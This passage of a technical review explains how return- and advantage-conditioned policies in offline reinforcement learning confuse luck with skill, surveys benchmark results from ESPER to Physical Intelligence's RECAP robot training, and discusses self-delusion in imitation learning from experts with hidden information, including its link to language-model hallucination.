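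Their other criticism is that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards, since its adversarial term concerns only the next state. Paster and colleagues' pseudocode suggests that this problem is smaller than it sounds. The clustering network reads only states and actions, so it can't sort episodes by a lucky reward that affected neither, and averaging the returns within each cluster removes the noise. The problem remains if people respond to rewards that the state doesn't record, for example by doubling their stake after a win. Their later actions would then reveal earlier luck, and the state predictor could not detect it.

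Neither method can separate choice from luck unless the two vary separately in the data. The drivers with radios chose the shortcut mostly when the gates were open. Clusters based on the road pass the test on these drivers' log, because the road is already part of the history and adds no information for the state predictor. The cluster averages are 24 minutes for the shortcut and 30 for the main road, so both methods would choose the shortcut, which takes an agent without a radio 40 minutes on average. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the data match the environment, whereas the gates were open on 90% of the recorded shortcut trips and will be open on only half of this agent's.

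The best result is also limited by the behaviour in the data. Suppose a route has two junctions in a row, each with a good turn that saves ten minutes, and every recorded driver took exactly one of the good turns, some at the first junction and some at the second. Every trip saved ten minutes, so no label or summary represents saving twenty. A value-based method can evaluate each turn separately and combine the two, which researchers call stitching. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still falls short at this.

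### Whether the gains held up

Other groups have rerun both methods as baselines for their own. The most realistic test is by Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. They trained on 30 hours of driving by the autopilot of a road simulator and measured a score that combines progress and safety:

| Method | Familiar town | New town |
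|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 45.6 |
| Decision transformer | 55.2 | 47.6 |
| ESPER | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Dichotomy of Control | 56.9 | 54.4 |
| Trajectory transformer | 58.3 | 54.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| The autopilot | 74.0 | 75.3 |

In the familiar town, the differences between the decision transformer, ESPER and Dichotomy of Control are no larger than the variation between training runs. In the new town, Dichotomy of Control beats the decision transformer more clearly, by about seven points, but the trajectory transformer does as well without any protection against luck. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic is too complex, and the episodes too long, for the adversarial training to work properly.

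Their own method trains two predictors of the return rather than looking for a summary free of luck. Only one predictor sees the latest state, so when the two disagree strongly, something unpredictable has just affected the return. On those stretches, the policy gets no target and copies the data. Elsewhere, the target covers only the rewards up to the next such stretch. This works best if the data come from a competent driver, as they did here, because the policy copies the driver where the situation is most uncertain.

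ESPER also supplied the average-return labels in the 2024 Connect Four tests by Tang and colleagues, where those labels worked better than actual returns. The same study included walking and running tasks with an adversary and measured the return against the worst of eight opponents. ESPER beat the decision transformer on five of nine datasets but did much worse on the three with a hopping robot, scoring 103 to the transformer's 330 on one of them. ESPER's labels average over the opponents in the data, so it does not guarantee good returns against the worst one.

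It is also unclear how much the adversarial training contributes. *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that summarises each episode in a latent variable and predicts both the actions and the return from it. The training doesn't penalise information about luck, yet the paper reports competitive results on several benchmarks, including Connect Four. ESPER's success in Connect Four may therefore not depend on its adversarial penalty, though these results can't settle the question.

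*ACT* (2023) confirmed that ESPER is robust to luck in the puzzle 2048, while the decision transformer and behavior cloning on the top 10% of episodes are not. The paper's own method, which conditions on estimated advantage, did better than ESPER and reached the winning tile in every game.

In 2025, Tang and colleagues compared their method for games involving both chance and an opponent with the decision transformer and their own earlier method, but not with ESPER or Dichotomy of Control. The problem remains for plain return conditioning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still listed it as a fundamental limitation of the approach in March 2026.

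## Conditioning on estimated value or advantage

ESPER labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. A more direct way to keep luck out of the label is to estimate how good each action is on average and condition the policy on a high estimate. Here, the value V(s) is the behaviour policy's average return-to-go from state s, rather than its success rate, and Q(s, a) is the same average after action a. The advantage is still Q(s, a) − V(s).

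In the gambling game, V is the data's average return of −2.17. The three advantages are:

- **Large gamble:** −5 + 2.17 = −2.83
- **Small gamble:** −2.5 + 2.17 = −0.33
- **Sure payment:** 1 + 2.17 = +3.17

Every play of the large gamble is now labeled −2.83, whether it won or lost. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage always takes the sure payment and averages 1, which was not possible by conditioning on any target return.

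### How luck gets back into the label

The engineer has to estimate the advantage, and the simplest estimate is the return that followed minus V(s). This estimate is right on average but wrong for almost every play. A large gamble gets 5 + 2.17 = 7.17 if it wins and −12.83 if it loses. Half the plays of each gamble therefore get a positive estimate, as do all the sure payments. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage then takes each gamble a quarter of the time and averages −1.375. Conditioning on a return of 1 or more gave the same result, because subtracting the same number from every return doesn't change their order.

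Engineers often use a stricter definition of "good", such as the top 40% or the top 10% of recorded actions. If the advantages are exact, this does little or no harm here. If they come from single returns, it makes things much worse (the table assumes that ties are broken at random):

| Actions labelled good | Average return, exact advantages | Average return, advantages from single returns |
|---|---|---|
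| Advantage above zero | 1 | −1.375 |
| Top 40% | 0.42 | −2.18 |
| Top 10% | 1 | −5 |

Noise in the label is harmless as long as better actions get the "good" label at least as often as worse ones. With a threshold of zero, each gamble gets it half the time and the sure payment always does, so the policy still improves on the data. With a threshold at the top 10%, only the large gamble gets it.

### How far ahead to look

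There is a compromise between using the whole return and relying entirely on an estimate. The engineer adds up the rewards of the next N steps and lets the value function stand in for everything after that:

A ≈ r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(s_{t+N}) − V(s_t)

The label includes luck from the first N steps, while V averages over later luck. If each step adds the same amount of independent luck, the typical error grows with the square root of N, so a 10,000-step look-ahead is about 14 times as noisy as a 50-step one. But a shorter look-ahead depends more on V, and if V is wrong by more than the action's real effect, the label mostly reflects the error in V.

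Even with N = 1, the label depends on the random outcome of one step. The gambling game lasts only one step, so shortening the look-ahead does not reduce the randomness in its labels. Only a separate estimate of Q(s, a), averaged over many plays of the same action, removes this randomness completely.

A short look-ahead also helps with stitching. On the route with two junctions, each good turn saves ten minutes, and every recorded driver took exactly one. If half took the first and half the second, and all of them reach the second junction in the same state, the value is 10 at the first junction and 5 at the second. Looking one step ahead, the good turn at the first junction has an advantage of 10 + 5 − 10 = +5, and the bad turn has 0 + 5 − 10 = −5. The good turn at the second junction also has an advantage of +5, so a policy conditioned on positive advantages takes both good turns and saves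 twenty minutes. When the advantage is computed over the whole trip, both turns at the first junction score 10 − 10 = 0, so the label doesn't distinguish between them.

### Two early versions

*ACT* (advantage-conditioned transformer) tests several of these estimates. One network learns V, a second learns Q where it is needed, and a transformer predicts actions from the history and the estimated advantage. Another network predicts roughly the highest advantage found in the data for each state, and this prediction serves as the target.

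The advantage label was Q − V in random environments. In tasks where the whole reward comes at the end, it was the full return minus V, which the paper calls "functionally equivalent" to the return-to-go. With the second label, the highest advantage in the gambling game would be 7.17, and the policy would always take the large gamble.

When conditioned on the estimated advantage Q − V, *ACT* beat the decision transformer on four walking and running tasks with random noise added to the actions. A policy trained to imitate the best 10% of episodes got sharply worse as training went on, because it copied lucky runs. On nearly deterministic tasks where the reward came only at the end, the decision transformer scored 88.0 on average and *ACT* 81.7. Two value-based methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, scored 62.7 and 13.4. Estimating values can evidently hurt performance when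 luck has little effect on the outcome.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the target return and changed the training instead. They first train a critic, a network that predicts the mean μ and spread σ of the return after each action. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions while keeping down a penalty based on

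(target − μ) / σ

The penalty discourages actions whose average return is far from the target, even if they once reached the target by luck. In Yang and colleagues' bandit test with the neglected good action, the method came close to the best possible average return. On the nine standard walking and running datasets, the average score rose from 77.7 to 82.4, though about 70% of the gain came from one dataset.

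Dividing by σ looks like a mistake when options differ in risk. With a target of 5 in the gambling game, the large gamble scores (5 + 5)/10 = 1 and the small gamble scores 7.5/3.5 = 2.1. The sure payment scores far higher because it has almost no spread. The penalty therefore pushes the policy towards the large gamble. This problem couldn't appear in the bandit experiment because its two arms always have the same variance.

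### Turning up the label

An exact label may still move a policy only a little, as imitating successes often does. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, borrowed a remedy from image generation. A diffusion model produces an image, or here an action, by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. Guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to each step. In their method, CFGRL, the prompt is the label "good":

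step = (1 − w) · step without the label + w · step with the label

One network supplies both versions, because training leaves out the label 10% of the time. Ideally, the resulting policy is

π_w(a | s) ∝ π0(a | s) · P(good | s, a)^w

When the weight w is 0, the policy imitates the data, and when w is 1, it is the usual conditioned policy. Larger weights move the policy further in the same direction. The operator can choose w after training, whereas most competing methods need a new training run for each setting.

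Frans and colleagues prove that multiplying π0 by any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the true advantage never lowers the average return. The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality, which implies that two quantities that both rise with the advantage can't be negatively correlated. Russo's guarantee for success conditioning is the case where the function is the success rate.

Frans and colleagues label an action good in their experiments if its estimated advantage is at least zero. P(good | s, a) is then either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. But larger weights usually improved the results, a mismatch they acknowledge. The extra gain presumably arises because the network doesn't separate good and bad actions sharply, which the theorem doesn't cover.

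When labels are noisy, the weight also matters in theory, because guidance strengthens whatever preference the labels contain, including a preference for actions that were merely lucky. In the gambling game, when labels come from single returns and the threshold is zero, a weight of 3 raises the share of the sure payment from 50% to 80% and the average return from −1.375 to 0.05. When the top 40% are labelled good instead, the same weight lowers the average return from −2.18 to −2.32.

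The researchers compared CFGRL with other ways of turning the same value function into a policy, on 17 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. CFGRL had the best average, or tied for it, on 13. Two of the tasks were mazes with teleporters that send the robot to a random exit. CFGRL did best in one, with 49% success against 35% for the next-best method, but in the other it had 19% success against 38% for flow Q-learning.

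A second version needs no value function. The label is a goal the agent later reached, and guidance contrasts the goal-conditioned policy with an unconditioned policy cloned from the same data. Reaching a goal is a yes-or-no event, so P(goal | s, a) already averages over chance outcomes, and a higher guidance weight is safe in principle. With a weight of 3, success rates rose on 17 of 24 tasks and fell on three. In one giant maze, success rose from 4% to 30%. The theorem still compares the result only with the unconditioned policy, and it assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. Frans and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation.

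### RECAP and a robot that makes espresso

The largest test so far is *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It uses a method called RECAP to train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The policy has a language-and-vision network of about 4 billion parameters and a further 860 million for generating actions, far more than any policy described above.

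A separate, smaller network estimates value. The agent loses one point per step and receives a large penalty if the episode fails, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps left until the task is done. The network learns to predict which of 201 bins the actual return-to-go falls into, and the estimated value is the average over the predicted distribution. This estimate falls suddenly when the agent drops a shirt.

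In the later stages of training, RECAP calculates the advantage over 50 steps, about one second of movement. The advantage is the fall in the expected number of steps to completion, minus the 50 steps taken. If the expected number falls by 70, the advantage is +20, and if it falls by only 30, the advantage is −20. The program compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the line "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's text input. When the policy is in use, the line is always "Advantage: positive".

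Before a robot practises a task, the model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks, labelled in this way. The researchers then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the one task, all marked positive, and repeat a cycle:

1. **Collect.** The robots attempt the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, a human operator takes over to correct a mistake.
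2. **Re-estimate.** The value network trains on all the data for the task so far.
3. **Relabel and retrain.** The policy trains on the same data with new advantage labels.

Both networks restart from their pre-trained versions in every round, which the researchers found useful for preventing drift.

The threshold largely replaces the guidance used in CFGRL. During the practice rounds, the researchers usually set it so that about 40% of the robots' own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, they chose about 10%. They avoided high guidance weights because these pushed the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. Training leaves out the label 30% of the time, so moderate guidance is still possible, but the main results don't use it.

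Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value network predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always make good corrections. For these corrections, the label records who was acting, and the theorem about advantages doesn't apply.

Luck can affect the labels through the 50 steps, for instance when a careless grab catches a sleeve. It can affect them more in pre-training, which uses the whole episode's return so that the value network runs only once per example. Amin and colleagues call this a higher-variance estimate and report that it works well with large, diverse data. But the gambling game shows that more data alone can't correct such labels. A likelier reason for the good results is that pre-training used demonstrations by competent people, which included few reckless actions that could succeed by luck. This is a guess, because none of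 the experiments varies the look-ahead or the amount of luck.

### What the robots gained

The main measure is throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task, before it practises.

| Task | Time limit | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up by half over two rounds |
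| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput fell after one round, then reached double the starting level |

Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and others assembled boxes for use in a factory. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the labels themselves help, because those two rounds used only the robots' own attempts, 300 per round, with no human corrections.

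In another experiment, the robots had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds, they succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without human intervention, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

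On the T-shirt task, RECAP had by far the highest throughput of three methods that use the value estimates. Advantage-weighted regression imitates every recorded action but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. It succeeded reasonably often, but the robot was slow. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, directly adjusts the probability of each action according to its advantage. It was stable only with very small updates, and it did not perform well.

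All three methods trained on the data collected for RECAP's final model. Amin and colleagues regard this as a slight advantage for the other two methods, since the data came from a better policy than those methods would have produced themselves. But PPO is designed to train on fresh data from its own policy, and here it didn't. Both alternatives also started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels. The comparison therefore supports RECAP as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

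### Reproductions in 2026

The most informative reproduction is by Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, who tested the offline part of RECAP on a two-armed robot that poured water and folded towels. They ran ten trials per task, with and without a person disturbing the robot:

| Method | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successes only | 35% | 20% |
| RECAP, 50 recovery episodes | 55% | 30% |
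| RECAP, 100 recovery episodes | 75% | 60% |
| RePO-VLA, same data as the row above | 70% | 65% |

Each figure averages two tasks, so one trial changes it by five percentage points, and the last two rows are effectively tied. The gain over imitation is large enough to take seriously, although RECAP also learned from recovery episodes.

Liufu and colleagues' tests of their own method separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the data. With all the recovery data for towel folding, a policy without value labels succeeded in 20% of undisturbed trials, and one with them succeeded in 70%. The trained policy then succeeded in 22 of 30 trials when conditioned on high value and in 14 of 30 when conditioned on low value. The label evidently affects the robot's behaviour, but the robot still folded the towel almost half the time when given the low-value label. With only a quarter of the recovery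 data, value labels gave no overall benefit over a simpler method that imitated demonstrations and corrections.

Their labels give every step of a successful episode the highest value, so a careless action that happened to work gets full credit. The steps of failed episodes are scored by how closely they resemble successful ones, and this score shrinks towards the end. These labels are not averages in the sense used here. The results show that telling a model which behaviour was good can help, but not that the labels exclude the effects of luck.

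*SOP* (2026) adapted RECAP to train one policy for several shop tasks, with a value network that stayed fixed during practice. The shared policy matched a specialist at restocking a freezer, at 75%, and did slightly worse on an open cooler, at 80% against 86%. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used Evo-RL, a related cycle of practice and retraining, as a baseline. Two rounds of 20 attempts, with human corrections, raised success at folding clothes from 75% to 90%. Under different lighting, the retrained policy's success rate fell to 65%, still above the original policy's 55%.

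### What is left of the original promise

RECAP relies entirely on a value function with hundreds of millions of parameters to distinguish skill from luck, although upside-down reinforcement learning was meant to make value functions unnecessary. Conditioning has become a way of turning value estimates into behaviour. When those estimates don't separate skill from luck, supervised learning still can't distinguish them.

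RECAP still keeps much of the original appeal because it avoids bootstrapping, the part of value learning that caused the most trouble. Its value network learns to predict observed returns, so both networks learn by ordinary supervised training.

This matters more for large action models than it did for the small networks of 2019. Models that generate movements by gradual refinement don't readily provide the probability of a given action, which policy-gradient methods need. Weighted regression avoids that problem but gives much of the data almost no influence. A conditioned policy can learn from all the data, including failures, because the label marks which actions were bad. Kumar and colleagues made the same argument earlier for learning from poor demonstrations, though their label was not as good.

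The drawback is that the value estimates reflect the performance of the people and policies that produced the data, so each round improves on that mixture and needs new attempts to go further. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy estimate of Q, which could evaluate a better policy than the one in the data, would in principle do better, but they chose the simpler estimate because it was highly reliable. They also note that their robots explore little beyond what chance variation and human corrections provide.

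Robots may not need the value network. The main method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* has none and imitates only the actions in successful episodes. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the end of the episode and searches the successful episodes for similar moments. The policy then trains on those moments more often, which partly corrects for the fact that successful episodes tend to under-represent difficult states. The robots had a good start from expert demonstrations and corrections, and the method then reached success rates of 93% to 99% on five tasks, with 120 trials each. On packaging phones, it raised the rate from 79% to 98%.

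## Hidden information: actions copied without their reasons

Averaging over luck does not help when the recorded agents knew something that the record leaves out. In the gambling game, the large gamble was a bad choice that sometimes paid off, and a good estimate of its average value shows this. But when the drivers with radios took the shortcut, it was usually the right road given what they had heard. The shortcut's average time in the log is correct for them and wrong only for an agent without a radio.

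An agent that copies such a record lacks the information, so it can't choose as well as the people it imitates. It may also have a delusion, a separate problem in which it treats its own choices as if somebody with the information had made them.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain delusion with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ opens box a and sees the result o. The expert never opens the wrong box, so the joint distribution is very simple:

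| Prize is in (θ) | Expert opens (a) | Result (o) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 1/2 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 1/2 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 0 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 0 |

A model trained on a and o alone predicts the expert faultlessly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty.

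The trouble starts when the model takes the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and then predicts the result in the same way as before:

P(prize | a = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The model is certain of a prize whichever box it opens, but half the time it will find the frog. The mistake is in the factor P(θ | a = 1). When the expert opened box 1, that revealed where the prize was, but a random choice reveals nothing. Treating the choice as an intervention puts the original probabilities of θ back in:

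P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a = 1) · P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Statisticians call this a back-door adjustment. It requires knowing what causes what, which the frequencies alone don't show. Suppose a contestant had chosen a box first and an assistant had then put the prize in it. The table would be the same, but choosing a box would determine where the prize was, and the right answer would be 1.

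The correction doesn't help the agent find the prize, since no one can do better than 1/2 without knowing θ. False certainty does harm when the agent has another option, such as lifting a lid to look before choosing. The expert never needs to look, so a copy of the expert won't look either, and the model predicts that looking would gain it nothing.

### A wrong guess that confirms itself

In longer tasks, a delusion can grow. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

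Suppose a model trained on the expert's games pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six. The lack of a payout divides them by only three. The odds therefore double, and the model's probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. A second failure on the same arm raises it to 1/2. If the model counted only the payout as evidence, the first failure would have lowered the probability to 1/13.

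Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of 20 pulls in which arm 1 was the best. In one game, the model chose arm 3 for 19 of the 20 pulls, although the game produced only five payouts. In another, it mostly pulled arm 2. It settled on arm 1 only in the remaining game. When they treated past pulls as interventions, the model ended up mostly pulling arm 1 in all three games.

More data doesn't fix this. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a network with memory on an unlimited supply of expert games from the same problem. The network closely matched the deluded formula and did much worse than the expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls this behaviour "latching" and reports that small changes to the problem can determine whether it happens.

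Vuorio and colleagues also give an example from driving. People slow down when they have heard a forecast of ice, even if they can't see any on the road. A self-driving car trained on their trips without the forecast might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

### Is choosing a goal also an action?

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to policies conditioned on a result. Their reasoning has four steps:

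1. A hidden fact influences the result.
2. In the data, the result is therefore evidence about the hidden fact.
3. When the policy is in use, nobody has observed the result. An operator has chosen it as a target without knowing the hidden fact, and that choice is an action.
4. An action chosen in ignorance of a fact is no evidence about it.

They conclude that a policy conditioned on the target acts on false information, and that this is why goal-conditioned planning fails in general.

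A stock-trading example from Douglas and colleagues shows that step 2 does not always hold. A share is equally likely to rise or fall, and an expert who can tell which is about to happen buys or sells accordingly. The record contains the trades and the profits, but not what the expert knew. Since the expert profits either way, a profit is no evidence about the direction of the price. A policy conditioned on profit therefore buys half the time, as it would with no target, and profits on half its trades. The delusion comes one step later, when the model has bought the share and predicts that it is certain to profit.

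A small change to the example makes all four steps hold. Suppose the price rises by 10 on one day in ten and falls by 5 on the others, so the expert earns 10 by buying before a rise and 5 by selling before a fall. A policy conditioned on earning 10 always buys, as if the price were sure to rise, so it earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average. Buying and selling at random, as often as the expert did, would earn 2.8 on average, so always buying is a spurious strategy.

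The methods that deal with luck fail in the same way here. In the expert's record, buying earns 10 on average, selling earns 5, and the overall average is 5.5, so the estimated advantage is +4.5 for buying and −0.5 for selling. These figures are correct for the expert, but an agent without the expert's knowledge would earn −3.5 by buying and 3.5 by selling.

Acting on false information isn't always harmful. A target of 5 also falsely implies that the price is sure to fall, but the policy then always sells, which is the best it could do without knowing more.

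The argument also applies when the result depends on luck and nobody knew the hidden fact, as with the coin-tossing drivers. Step 1 only requires that something outside the agent's control influences the result.

The engineer needs to intervene on the action, rather than on the target, and compare how likely the target is under each action. The result comes after the action, so setting the result from outside would break the connection between them, and the policy would ignore the target and copy the expert's habits.

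### Learning from its own attempts: the padlock

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no further help from the expert. The model acts, a program records what happens, and the model trains on those records.

Their test was a simulated padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they need at most 15 flips.

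A model can learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but not the other five. When an expert flips one of the last five switches, it ends up in the right position. The model learns this pattern, so after flipping those switches itself, it predicts that the padlock will open.

The researchers trained a small transformer on expert games and then on its own games, with the failures marked. They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions of whether the padlock would open and the true probabilities. The paper's formal definition instead compares probabilities of actions.

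| Training data | Delusion | Accuracy at finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | – | 0.05% |

The first delusion figure is the natural logarithm of 4. A model would get that score if it were certain of an event whose true probability was one in four.

Delusion fell by a factor of eight, but accuracy hardly changed. A player who sets the ten fixed switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once tries six of their 32 combinations, which would open the padlock 19% of the time. Both versions of the model were close to that rate. A more persistent player could try all 32, but the retrained model had apparently not learned to keep searching, even though its predictions had become more realistic.

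The expert games were still useful, as the result for random play shows. The model learned the ten fixed digits from them, and retraining on its own attempts then corrected its false predictions about the rest. Douglas and colleagues prove that this correction works in general if each new attempt starts with a freshly drawn hidden fact and the model observes what really follows. Nobody has to reveal the hidden fact. In theory, repeated retraining can also improve the model's choices.

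### Asking what the expert would have done

Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching. It requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training. At each step:

1. The agent predicts the expert's next action, then draws its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert, who can see the situation the agent is in, gives the action the expert would have taken.
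3. Training raises the probability that the agent gave to the expert's answer.
4. The agent's own action is the one that takes effect, and the game continues from there.

The agent also learns to predict observations in the ordinary way, from what actually happens.

This works because the agent chose its earlier actions without knowing the hidden fact, so across many games those actions are related to the expert's answers only through their effects. Suppose the agent has pulled arm 3 of the slot machine once and won nothing. Arm 3 is then the best arm with probability 1/13, so the expert answers "arm 3" about 14% of the time, and the agent learns to repeat the arm that often. A model trained on the expert's own games would repeat it 27% of the time.

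The procedure is much like DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations that a learner gets into. DAgger was meant to stop small mistakes from leading the learner into situations missing from the data. A good enough model trained on enough data would need this help less, but when facts are hidden from the learner, the error remains however good the model is.

Recorded games can't replace the live expert. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer applies. The engineer could switch to another recorded game that begins with the agent's action, but the hidden fact may differ in that game. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

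### Recording the missing fact, or inferring it

The simplest remedy is to add the missing information to the record. If the agent will also have that information when it acts, the delusion disappears.

Recording the hidden information helps even if the agent will never see it. If the drivers' log showed whether the gates were open on each trip, an engineer could weight open and closed days by how often each occurs, and would see that an agent without a radio should take the main road.

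Vuorio and colleagues' method infers the hidden facts when nobody has recorded them. The agent first explores the environment, and a network learns to infer these facts from how the environment responds. The agent's choices can't bias the network's inferences, because the agent made them without knowing the facts. The same network then labels the expert's recorded games with the facts it infers, and a policy learns to imitate the expert given those labels.

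The researchers tested the new method on the slot machine and three simulated control tasks. In one of these, a moon lander, the left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. The researchers added randomness to the tasks, which made the delusion more likely. Plain imitation did much worse than a policy that received the hidden facts. The new method matched DAgger on two of the control tasks and came close on the third, without asking the expert anything during training. But it needs access to the environment and assumes the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode.

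*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates two kinds of hidden cause: facts the expert can see, and disturbances the expert can't see but that still affect both the situation and the expert's actions. Asking the expert for more information removes only the first kind.

### What an informed teacher can't pass on

In 2026, language-model researchers were using a method closely related to counterfactual teaching, called on-policy self-distillation. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes a form in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is usually also given a verified solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions at each point in the attempt.

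The student trains on its own attempts, so by Ortega and colleagues' argument it shouldn't learn to mistake its own words for an expert's. But it still can't see the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that even the best possible student can only match the teacher's predictions averaged over the information the student can't see. When a small model took over failed attempts, it reached the right answer in 77% of cases if it could see the solution and in 37% if it couldn't.

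A student trained on that average can learn bad habits, because a teacher that has the answer doesn't need to check it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the method can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty. According to a critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the student learns to skip a stage of reasoning that it needs when it works alone.

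*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a similar problem with images. The teacher sees an enlarged view of the relevant part of a picture, while the student has to choose which parts to enlarge. Imitating the teacher made the student use its tools less. Similarly, the expert with the two boxes already knows where the prize is, so the expert never demonstrates looking for it.

### When delusion is absent or harmless

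Delusion needs a hidden fact that influenced both the recorded actions and what happened next. Even then, it may not matter:

- **The agent's observations reveal the fact.** *RAIL* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for imitation without any loss, which is that the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the teacher's action once one knows what the student sees.
- **The environment provides most of the evidence.** Vuorio and colleagues expect little delusion if the environment's responses say more about the hidden fact than the expert's actions do. They expect the most when the expert always acts the same way on a given fact and the environment is noisy.
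- **The fact doesn't affect the reward.** *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that imitation can still be optimal in this case, provided that the expert data cover the circumstances the agent will meet.

An engineer who can draw a diagram of what causes what can use a more general test. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a condition on such diagrams that is necessary and sufficient for imitation to be feasible from the diagram and the demonstrations. When the condition fails, detailed knowledge of the expert's behaviour may still make imitation possible.

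Treating one's own actions as evidence can even be useful. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The student writes random digits. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. The teacher would always succeed if it wrote the string itself, but its advice teaches the student nothing, because the student's earlier digits give no clue to the last one. A model trained on strings the teacher wrote would succeed every time, because it would choose the first digit at random and treat it as evidence of what the rest should be.

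Here, the first digit does determine what the others should be, just as the contestant's choice determined where the assistant put the prize. Similarly, a novelist can make a character's name Maxwell by writing it, whereas guessing that Maxwell wrote a certain research paper doesn't make it true.

### False statements by language models

In a hypothetical example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who named an author in its training data usually knew who it was, so the model then treats the name in the text as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and continues accordingly. Ortega and colleagues had earlier imagined a fast-food assistant that keeps claiming cheeseburgers are on the menu, even though the customer keeps correcting it.

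According to this explanation, models learn to guess by imitating people who had more information than the models have, and then treat their own guesses as evidence.

There is good support for the first claim. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that as models learned unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning, their tendency to make false statements rose linearly. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran a more direct test. They fine-tuned a small model on answers to the same prompts, varying only how many of the factual claims in those answers the model already knew. They then asked for biographies of 500 people:

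| Claims in training that the model knew | Refusals | Claims that were supported, when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, so the model evidently learned when to answer from whether it already knew the content of the answers it was trained to write. The test is limited because it used only one model, the answers differed somewhat in length across the three sets, and the more cautious version of the model also gave fewer correct facts in total.

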